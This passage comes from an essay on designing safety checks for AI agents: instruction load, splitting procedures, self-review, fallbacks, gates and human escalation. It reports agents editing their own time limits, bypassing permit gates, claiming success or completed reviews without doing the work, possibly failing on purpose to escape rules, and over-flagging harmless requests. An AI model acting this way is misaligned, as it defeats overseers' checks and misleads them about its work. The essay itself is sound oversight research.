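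*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for the second premise with the example of an instruction file with more than twenty rules. The agent forgets some of them by the fifth step, and past a certain point each new rule competes with the others for its attention.

Eliav's essay experiment supports this. Every prompt included the same five rules about things like length, but when a prompt had 80 rules, almost no essay followed even those five. The added rules must have made the five harder to follow. Some of the difficulty may come from direct conflict between rules, though, because an essay that must include dozens of particular words is harder to keep to a set length.

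*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoided such conflicts by using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini got 95% of the replacements right when given about 37 or 38 rules, and a smaller share when given more. It is an old, small model, so the threshold is weak evidence about current agents' limits, but the decline suggests that adding rules can reduce compliance even when they don't conflict.

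More instructions don't always have this effect. In McMillan's test, a longer configuration file made no detectable difference to how often a coding agent followed one rule. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with and without such files and found that the agents generally followed the files' instructions. Agents with the files explored and tested more, which raised costs by over 20% on average, but they didn't solve significantly more tasks. The most likely explanation is that load depends much more on how many demands apply to the same piece of work than on how long the file is.

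### Ten checks or forty

To test the conclusion with invented numbers, suppose an agent carries out each check 95% of the time when the protocol has ten checks and 60% of the time when it has forty.

| | Ten checks | Forty checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent does each check | 95% | 60% |
| Average number done | 9.5 | 24 |
| Chance that it does all of them, if independent | 60% | About 1 in 750 million |

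The short protocol is far better if assurance requires completing every check in a protocol and ten checks are enough. If safety depends on all forty, the short protocol doesn't provide it either, and the completion rate improves only because the operator requires fewer checks.

The long protocol is better if each check catches a different fault and all the faults are equally likely and harmful, because it would catch 60% of them and the short one would catch 24%. But checks are rarely equally valuable. If the short protocol's ten checks cover 80% of the expected harm, it prevents 76% of that harm, while the long one still prevents 60%. The two protocols prevent equal harm when those ten checks cover about 63% of the expected harm (0.60 divided by 0.95).

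It also matters whether the operator knows which checks the agent missed. If the agent reports every gap, the long protocol leaves an average of 16 checks for someone else to do, and the short one leaves 30.5, counting the 30 that the operator cut. If the agent doesn't report its gaps, someone would have to redo all 40 to be sure of them under either protocol. The short protocol then has an advantage, because nobody mistakes the 30 cut checks for completed ones.

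The invented numbers probably understate how well the long protocol would work. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results in Eliav's experiment would mean it followed about 9.9 of ten rules and 38.6 of forty. Kutomanov notes that when IFScale required 500 keywords, its maximum, the best models still included 68% of them, or about 340. Adding rules made a perfect result much less likely, but the models still followed more rules in total.

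The numbers may also make the short protocol look more reliable than it is. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites evaluations in which coding agents followed individual policies about 80 to 86% of the time. If errors were independent, an agent with those rates would follow all ten in only 10 to 21% of runs.

A lighter protocol is therefore easiest to defend when a few checks matter much more than the others and the others interfere with them. A low completion rate alone isn't enough reason to cut checks.

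### Objections to cutting

Cutting a check removes protection if the agent was carrying it out at least some of the time. An operator can find out whether cutting is worthwhile by running the same jobs with and without the less important checks and counting how many of the important ones the agent completes. If cutting 30 checks raises completion of the other ten from 93% to 95%, the operator gains an average of 0.2 checks per run and loses however many of the 30 the agent was completing.

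None of these studies measures whether a long safety protocol prevents more harmful actions than a shorter one, so the safest checks to cut are duplicates and those that software can take over. *LLM-as-Code* argues that a workflow's rules can be enforced only if they aren't left to the model at all. If a program confirms that the tests have run, the agent has one less thing to remember and the operator keeps the protection.

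Better models may make the cuts unnecessary, which is a good reason to treat them as temporary, keep a list of them, and try the full protocol again with each new model. Anthropic's engineers did something similar when they removed context resets that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed. But operators also give better models longer jobs, so the load may grow along with the capacity. And a protocol that is too long for today's models needs a remedy now.

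Finally, an agent could claim that it can't follow a rule just to get out of it, so the operator should test such claims. Claude Sonnet 4's failure to read files one by one could have looked like inability until Shin took the batch tool away. Most claims of incapacity may well be honest, since none of the 21 admissions of failure in AgentSWE contradicted the record. But an agent could also fail the test on purpose. Moving the check to someone else is safer than dropping it, because an agent gains little by failing if the check still happens.

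### Rewriting and repeating the rules

Before cutting a rule, an operator can try rewriting it more clearly. *One Step at a Time* describes a test of DeepSeek V3.2 on business procedures from 12 fields. Rewriting the procedures raised its success rate from 61% to 83%. The new versions used "must" and "should" consistently, named the exact tool for each step, and spelled out thresholds and unusual cases. Changing only the keywords had made almost no difference in earlier trials.

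Some of the improvement came because the clearer text let the model infer answers without using the tools. Counting only runs in which it called at least half the expected tools, success rose from 61% to 78%.

Reminders can help too. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents follow open-source projects' rules about contributions made with AI. Compliance with rules about disclosing AI use and verifying the work rose to between 77% and 100% after a general reminder, a quotation of the rule, or one round of feedback from a checker that had the right answer. Kutomanov describes another experiment in which repeating every requirement at the end of conversations of up to 20 turns raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points.

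A reminder adds little burden if it comes just before the step it concerns. Repeating forty rules before every step would keep them all in view, as pinning does, but the agent would still have forty rules to follow.

### Giving the agent one part at a time

Splitting a procedure keeps all the checks but reduces how many the agent has to deal with at once. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, built a system of this kind at the bank BMO. It works like this:

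1. Before any cases arrive, a language model turns the written policy into a graph of small tasks. People review the graph and then freeze it.
2. For each task, ordinary software called the coordinator gives the agent only the relevant rules, the tools for that task, and the facts that earlier tasks established.
3. The agent returns its findings and evidence in a fixed format.
4. The coordinator checks the format, saves the findings and selects the next task from those the graph allows. It can retry a task if the result is invalid.

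In one test, agents handled 50 synthetic cases of customers disputing card payments. The graph had 26 tasks and nine decision points. The researchers compared STAGE with a single agent that received the whole policy and managed the procedure itself. "Strict success" meant reaching the correct outcome, attempting nothing forbidden, and completing every required operation, each after the ones it depended on.

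On the cases with the longest procedures, the single agent's strict success rate was 0% with all three models tested, while STAGE's was 70 to 91%. The single agent still completed 46 to 70% of the required operations on average. It also reached the correct outcome without attempting anything forbidden in 72 to 77% of runs, so a bank that looked only at outcomes would have thought the agent was doing fairly well.

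Two more versions help explain why STAGE worked. One gave the agent the whole policy at every task, and the other let the model choose the next task. The table shows the share of cases that succeeded in all three attempts. The second workflow is customer support for a telecoms company.

| | Disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Telecoms, GPT-5.6 Luna | Telecoms, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
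|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with the whole policy | 54% | 24% | 32.5% | 25% |
| STAGE, whole policy at every task | 64% | 16% | 70% | 25% |
| STAGE, model chooses the next task | 84% | 34% | 45% | 20% |
| STAGE | 96% | 90% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than the single agent when it was given the whole policy at every task, even though the coordinator still managed the procedure. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise of the argument for lighter protocols, because the tasks and tools stayed the same and only the amount of policy changed. It also suggests that an operator can get much of the benefit of a short protocol at each step without dropping any checks overall.

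Splitting usually costs more. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost between 5 and 14 times as much with STAGE as without it, although its most expensive workflow came to only 38 cents per case. Amazon Nova 2 Lite was cheaper with STAGE on the dispute cases. Luo, Chen and colleagues didn't measure the work of building, checking and updating the graphs, which could be the larger expense. They chose inexpensive models, so stronger models might gain less from STAGE. Outsiders can't repeat the dispute test because the bank's policies are private.

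### The price of following a fixed path

*One Step at a Time* tests a simpler version of the idea. A server releases one instruction and waits for the agent to report on that step before releasing the next, so the agent can't see later steps. The experiment covered 15,475 runs with four open-weight models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5.

With the whole procedure in the prompt, the models called at least half the expected tools in 76–95% of runs. Releasing one step at a time raised this to 95–99%. Runs that reached a correct answer while calling fewer than half the expected tools fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3%. On a business verification task, 31–49% of correct answers came from runs that skipped the prescribed tools when the prompt contained the whole procedure. Releasing one step at a time cut that share to 8% for Ministral and zero for the other models.

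These gains depend on the lenient standard. When a run had to include every expected tool, one-step delivery slightly reduced compliance for GLM 5 (from 87% to 84%) and Kimi K2.5 (from 89% to 83%). The benchmark doesn't list which tools each case requires, so the stricter standard may count legitimate shortcuts as failures. The results therefore show that agents skipped whole procedures less often, but not that they completed every check more often.

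Giving the agent one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mostly because the software re-sent the growing conversation at every step, and took more than twice as long. It also lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on procedures with many branches, where an agent may need to look ahead to choose the right one. On video classification, it fell by about 22 points. STAGE may have done well on branching workflows because its coordinator chooses the next task based on earlier results.

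An agent that follows a fixed path will repeat any mistakes built into it. In a warehouse inspection task, a faulty barcode tool gave the wrong result in 62 of 150 test cases. DeepSeek V3.2 got 45% of answers right when it followed the procedure step by step, and 57% when it could bypass the tool and read the barcode result from the input. Luo, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STAGE carries the same risk, since an error in the frozen graph would affect every case that reached it.

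Such errors are easier to find when each step leaves a record. In a customer-service procedure, one-step delivery initially lowered accuracy by 14 points. The records showed that the agent was considering whether to escalate a complaint before it considered whether the complaint had been resolved. Reversing the order reduced the loss to 4 points.

### Facts lost between parts

When different agents handle parts of a check, each depends on what the previous one passes on. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested this with simulated bank compliance checks. In one case, an agent had to find a company's hidden owner, look for the owner on a sanctions list, and escalate if necessary. The study measured how often the summaries passed between agents left out a fact that one agent had found.

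With Qwen2.5-32B, a fixed sequence of agents lost 9 of 16 such facts (56%), and a lead agent with specialised subagents lost 22 of 26 (85%). With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, the same setups lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18, respectively. A single agent lost none by definition, because it had no other agent to pass them to.

A fact missing from the summary could lead to a missed risk or a false alarm. If the summary left out a hidden owner, nobody checked that person against the sanctions list. If it left out a date of birth that cleared a customer, the next agent escalated the case unnecessarily. In both cases, one agent lost the information and another made the visible mistake.

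These models completed the job properly in only eight of 596 runs across all arrangements, so the experiment is better evidence of how splitting can fail than of how often it would fail with capable agents. The losses are a reason to specify which facts every handoff must include, or to store those facts where each agent can read them, as STAGE does. They don't rule out delegation, since requiring subagents greatly increased how many files agents covered in OverclaimBench.

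### Asking an agent to check its own work

An operator can also reduce the agent's workload during a task by leaving some checks until it has finished. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents running on ten models checked their own solutions to 89 command-line tasks. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state and ran the benchmark's official tests on it, so that they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test results.

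The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases without specific instructions to. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time. But they detected only 61% of wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

A passed check was therefore weak evidence that a solution was correct. On average, 32% of first solutions were correct, compared with 52% of those that passed the agent's own check. Self-checking was still worthwhile, because agents' work after their first complete solution raised the average success rate from 32% to 57%.

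Stronger models were much better at repairing errors but no better at detecting them:

| Model | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% |

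The detection rates suggest that operators can't rely on a better model to catch a larger share of its own mistakes. They don't show that a stronger model is a worse reviewer, because the errors that remain in its work are probably harder to spot. Training may help. Three Qwen models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points after they were trained on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing their solutions.

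The study used three language models to identify each first solution and the result of the agent's check. Their labels matched human-reviewed labels 77 to 87% of the time on a small sample, so small differences between the models being tested may not mean much.

### Asking another agent

An agent that overlooks a requirement while doing the work may overlook it again when checking. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested whether a reviewer that hadn't seen the work in progress would do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services and tests for them. The same model, restarted without the earlier conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the code. Sion and April counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected.

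| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model, starting fresh | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, starting fresh | 85.1% |

The builder tended to implement some details correctly without testing them. For example, the specification required protection against duplicate payments to apply to each user. The builder did this, but its tests would not have caught a later change that applied the protection to each login session instead. In five runs, each with this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests caught none of the ten instances, and the fresh reviewer's tests caught six.

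Using a different company's model didn't add anything here, but the experiment compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests, so the result doesn't show that different models are no use as reviewers.

The benefit of a fresh start was also uneven. The reviewer did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34. One of the three services showed no difference. Every program the builder produced was correct, so the experiment measured how well the tests caught planted faults, but not how often a reviewer would stop an agent's own bad work. The review used about 126,000 extra tokens per service.

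The researchers' measuring software ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This fault caused 282 of the 323 failures that the researchers had initially counted as invalid tests. Fixing it hardly changed the detection rates, but it made a large difference when the tests were used as a gate. The fresh reviewer's tests had blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs before the fix, and they still did so in eight runs after it.

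Leaving out every test that failed on the reference program reduced the number of wrongly blocked programs to two. But operators don't usually have a correct reference program, so they would need another way to find the bad tests. In one run, the builder refused to change its code and explained that the tests had failed because the software had called the tests without their inputs. It was right, and its objection helped the researchers find the fault. An operator who moves checks to another agent should let the first agent dispute a failed check and have someone other than the two agents decide who is right.

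## Failing gracefully when a check cannot be completed

However carefully an operator cuts, splits or moves the checks, agents will still leave some of them unfinished. A failure is graceful if someone finds out about the missing check and the agent's permissions or claims shrink to match. In practice, a system has to pass five tests:

1. Software detects the shortfall from records, such as the tool log, without relying on the agent's own account.
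2. The result carries an "unverified" mark that names the missing check.
3. Irreversible actions wait, or the agent loses the permissions that depended on the check.
4. The system keeps the finished checks, so that work can resume where it stopped.
5. All this costs little enough, in money, delay and false alarms, that operators leave it switched on.

Blocking the action when a check can't be completed isn't enough. A harness that throws out a 200-file review because one file timed out fails closed, but it also loses the other 199 reviews. An operator who often sees this happen will look for a way to turn off the check.

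### The 200-file review, step by step

Suppose an agent has to review 200 files before a team releases its software. It runs out of budget after 170 files, then reports that it has reviewed the repository and found two faults.

Before the run starts, software lists the 200 files and stores a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The harness logs every file whose full text reaches the agent. When the agent tries to finish, the harness compares the log with the list and finds that 30 files are missing from the log, regardless of what the agent reports. This catches skipped files, but not faults the agent overlooks in files it has read, as sometimes happened in OverclaimBench.

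The harness adds its own line to the top of the report, "170 of 200 files read, 30 unverified", and lists the 30. The agent keeps the permissions that can do little harm, so it can still file bug reports and propose fixes, which people can reject. It can't release the software until an agent or a person has reviewed the other 30 files. If the build records show that one component uses none of those files, the team could release that component now.

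The harness also saves the evidence for the 170 files along with their hashes. A new session then has to read only 90,000 tokens and write 15,000. If someone has edited five of the reviewed files in the meantime, their hashes no longer match and they go back on the list. (An unchanged file can also become unsafe because of a change in another file, so a careful operator would add the files that depend on those five.)

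Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At those prices, repeating the whole review would cost $11, and finishing it would cost $1.65. The real figures would be higher because harnesses resend earlier text, but finishing would cost so much less than starting over that an operator has little reason to skip the last 30 files.

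### A verdict between pass and fail

Many checks can return only "pass" or "fail", so a check that doesn't finish has to count as one or the other. Counting it as a pass hides the fact that it didn't finish, while counting it as a fail may lead the agent to start repairing work that has nothing wrong with it.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting AI agents, has three verdicts for the data packages that a recipient verifies: "passed", "rejected" and "pending retry". A package whose hash is wrong is rejected. If the network is briefly down and the recipient can't confirm where a package came from, the package is marked "pending retry". The recipient may keep it but can't publish it, even if everything else about it looks right.

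Luo and colleagues used a similar label in their study of how agents check their own work. They recorded "no effective result" when the checks didn't complete or produced nothing usable. One successful narrow check could count as a pass, even if most of the task's requirements remained untested. A report of a pass should therefore include what the check covered.

The "unverified" mark helps only if it reaches whoever acts on the result. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that ordinary summaries often keep a claim but omit that nobody has verified it, which makes monitors more likely to approve risky actions. Instructing the monitors to distrust unverified claims helped with some models but not others. Storing the status as structured data attached to the claim is safer because the status then doesn't depend on a model repeating it.

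### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had to deal with unverifiable components long before language models. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by. When the system approaches the limit of what is safe, a decision module switches control to the simpler one. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes this as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

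Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that somebody has:

1. The fast program sorts the list. Verified software lets it move items around but not add, delete or change them.
2. The same software checks that the finished list is in order.
3. If the fast program produces a wrong order or misses its deadline, bubble sort does the job instead.

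For 1,000 items, bubble sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while a good fast method needs about 10,000. Checking that the list is in order takes only 999. The system is therefore usually fast, and its output is correct even when the fast program's output is wrong. Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a person did the sorting.

Aircraft are harder, because software often can't determine whether a steering command is correct. Simplex instead makes an easier check, whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command. It rejects any command that might make that impossible and allows the rest. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft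 within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Many ordinary fallbacks keep performance and give up assurance, the reverse of a Simplex fallback. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) describes a virus scanner that sends information about a program to a server. If two servers in turn fail to answer in time, the scanner checks the program against a smaller database on the user's computer. The local scan always produces a verdict, but it can miss malware that the servers would have caught. The scanner blocks a program only if the verdict is "malicious", so a clean result from the local scan lets the program run, just as one from the full scan would. To pass the five tests, the scanner would have to mark the local result as weaker, restrict what the program can do, and repeat the full scan once a server is available.

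### Simplex for AI agents

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. The advanced controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the safety conditions hold. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe and doesn't need to be able to do the advanced controller's job.

Some engineering tasks have an obvious simple controller to fall back on. In *GURU* (2026), a system of agents for engineering and operations, a rules engine decides when to fall back to a validated program, such as a solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm. No verified program can review code or answer email, so the fallback for those jobs is usually to stop and leave things as they are.

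For this kind of work, a reasonable counterpart to staying within the aircraft's stability limits is taking only actions that simple software could undo. An agent that moves emails to a separate folder stays within those limits, because a short script can move them back. A script can't undo sending an email or permanently deleting one, so those actions should wait for approval. Sometimes an operator has to create a safe place to stop. For example, a team moving a database can keep the old copy running until the new one passes its checks.

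Sha's guarantee also holds only if the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. Agents can break these conditions. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a research agent whose experiments had a time limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts that when experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A fallback triggered by a deadline is therefore unreliable if the agent can edit the deadline.

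The fallback also shouldn't share the agent's weaknesses. *GURU* notes that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how far Simplex carries over to language models, because agents fail through faulty reasoning and missed instructions rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. Engineers can write equations for when an aircraft is stable, but not for whether an email reveals a secret. Simplex also lets operators replace the model without redoing the safety argument only under certain conditions, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates them. Simplex is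 therefore most convincing where software can recognise the dangerous action exactly, as it can with a delete command or a payment.

### Locked tools in a voice-agent test

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for voice agents that includes a gate of this kind. Simulated customers phone a utility company with two to four requests about bills and payments. The agent must get the caller's account number, full name and one other detail, such as a postal code. None of the account tools work until a verification tool confirms that these match.

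After three failed attempts, verification locks, but the agent can still transfer the caller to a person. The tool never reveals which detail was wrong. Once the caller passes, the account tools use only the verified account, so the agent can't open someone else's by supplying the wrong number.

Meyer and colleagues tested 14 voice systems and counted 3,798 calls. The agents respected the access restriction in 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict but made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8%. They did everything the caller needed in 29.1% of all counted calls. The restriction therefore protected accounts even when the agents were otherwise unreliable.

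An agent that never verifies the caller still passes this part of the test if it uses no account tools and reveals nothing, so the 99.0% doesn't show that agents verified callers well. Using no account tools and revealing nothing is the right way to fail under a privacy rule, though the customer still needs help from someone.

The gate also can't check what happens after it opens. The simulated callers considered their goals met in 2,072 calls, and 54% of those failed the benchmark's checks. A caller who hears that a payment went through can't see whether the agent recorded the right amount. The benchmark's grader compares such statements with the tool results after the call. An operator could make the same comparison and correct the agent while the customer is still on the line.

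### A critic that can report "unverified"

For many tasks, no fixed rule can show whether the work is correct, so a second model has to judge it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of organising checks for coding agents. It tests seven models on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench for command-line work and SWE-bench Verified for faults in real software.

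In four of the designs, a separate and cheaper model acted as a critic. It started without the agent's conversation, though in two designs it received a record of what the agent had done. It could run the finished work but was told not to change it. If it couldn't run a decisive check, for example because a tool was missing, it had to report the item as "unverified" and give the reason. It was also told that a check that didn't run proves nothing.

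The table compares the critic with other designs. Gains are in percentage points, averaged across the models, and costs are relative to the same agents with no added checks.

| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to test the work | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
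| Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The best critic raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 55.1% to 64.6%. The cost per solved task therefore stayed within about 7% of the original, so an operator would have little reason to switch the critic off. The rejecting gates told every agent that an automated check had found its work incomplete, though no such check had taken place. With the best of these gates, each solved task cost roughly 45 to 60% more.

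These results are for the critic as a whole. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with and without the instruction to report unverified items, so nobody knows how much that instruction contributed.

The design also gives the "unverified" report too little effect. The critic's final verdict must be "done" or "not done", and anything it couldn't check counts as not done. The agent then gets one chance to respond, and the harness accepts the new version without another review. If the critic reported that it couldn't test a payment system because it had no password, the agent might have no way to fix that, and the harness would still accept the work. To pass the five tests, the harness would have to attach the critic's remaining objections to the result and hold back any action that depends on them.

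Further rounds of review help with this. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one round, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four, so most of the gain came from the second round. The critic kept its earlier checklist as a record of what it had covered, but could not rely on its earlier verdict. It had to work out the requirements again, retest everything that had failed, and spot-check the most important items that had passed, in case the repairs had broken them. This is a sensible way to reuse finished checks after the work has changed.

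### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback can also keep the agent working with less capability. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user received a notice. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

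Falling back to Opus 4.8 resembles Simplex in that the fallback is less capable, so there is less to misuse, though Opus 4.8 is a complex model that nobody has formally verified. The trigger also differs, because the classifier had finished its check and found a possible risk. But the same switch would work for unfinished checks. If a classifier didn't respond in time, the system could send the request to the weaker model rather than let it through or refuse it.

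Users cared a great deal about disclosure. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, far less than the visible fallback. Researchers objected within hours, partly because users couldn't tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt. Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible.

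Cautious fallbacks also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. When it later redeployed the model with a new classifier, it reported that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users who get many false alarms have a reason to switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

### Guarantees with stated bounds

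An agent that can't prove everything can limit its claims to what it has proved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 entry points that developers already used for fuzz testing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes). They show that the programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor.

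The proofs don't cover a 100 MB input, which exceeds their size limit but might still be safe, or functions that the 239 entry points never reach. Because the size limit is explicit, an operator can enforce it with a few lines of code that refuse larger inputs or send them to an isolated machine. Software couldn't check an input against a broader claim such as "This library is secure."

The same approach works for less formal checks. "I found no faults in these 170 files" is a narrower claim than "the repository is safe", and a release system can use it to accept those files and hold the rest. The claim is still weaker than a proof because it depends on the agent's judgement of each file.

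### What gates miss

Sarajčić (2026), in *The agent said it ran the checks*, recommends a stop hook, a script that runs the project's checks whenever the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if they fail. The hook establishes that the declared checks ran, but he points out that it can't show whether the tests are good or cover the right things.

Retry limits can also make unverified work look successful. Sarajčić found that OpenAI's Codex could report a finished turn and return exit code 0, the usual signal for success, after the agent had used up its verification attempts. Software that looked only at the exit code would have counted the job as a success. The hook's record showed that the checks had not passed, so a release system should read that record. Retries need a limit because an agent facing an impossible check would otherwise never stop, but running out of attempts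 should produce an "unverified" result.

In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate that failed in several ways while he was building an app with Claude. He required every change to have a permit file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that the tests had passed. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. One attempted fix regenerated the evidence file at every upload, then rejected the upload because a file had changed, so nobody could upload anything.

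The worst failure came when the gate was working as designed. A change with a valid permit and passing tests made almost every page of the app go blank, because the tests had checked the page only while it was loading. Restoring the old version the normal way required waiting about ten minutes for the gate, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and rolled back three releases.

Meiklejohn was right to bypass the gate, because it was blocking the safest action available. One of Sha's conditions is that the simple component must be able to act in time. A gate should therefore let people return to a known working version without repeating every check, and it should log that they did so. Meiklejohn also added a test that fails if a page produces an uncaught error.

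A gate that checks only the outcome can also pass work done by the wrong method, much as outcome scores did in BABA-Bench. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent measuring the speed of a group of fruit flies used data from only one fly. Its answer passed the automatic check because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

### Escalating to people

When software can't settle a check, the last resort is usually a person, and people also have limited capacity. Passi and Singh describe Magentic-One, a system of five agents that answered a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which takes about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who received 20 such logs a day would need almost ten hours just to read them.

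Even a low rate of escalation can create a lot of work for staff. In the VAmoS calls, agents transferred 4.1% of calm callers and 7.6% of angry ones to a person, although none of the tasks required it. At those rates, a company that received 10,000 calls a day would have 410 to 760 transfers to handle. If it had staff for only 200, customers would wait, and managers would come under pressure to loosen the rules.

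Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. A person who approves hundreds of requests without time to read them is in this position. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and relevant expertise, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun. They also point out that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when failures are rare.

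Operators can reduce the load by having software retry and resume unfinished work before escalating what is left. In the 200-file review, a useful request would list the files still unread after two attempts, give the reason for each, and state that the release is on hold. It would then offer three options, which are paying for another session, releasing only the components that don't use those files, or accepting the risk. If nobody replies, the release stays on hold and the finished reviews stay saved.
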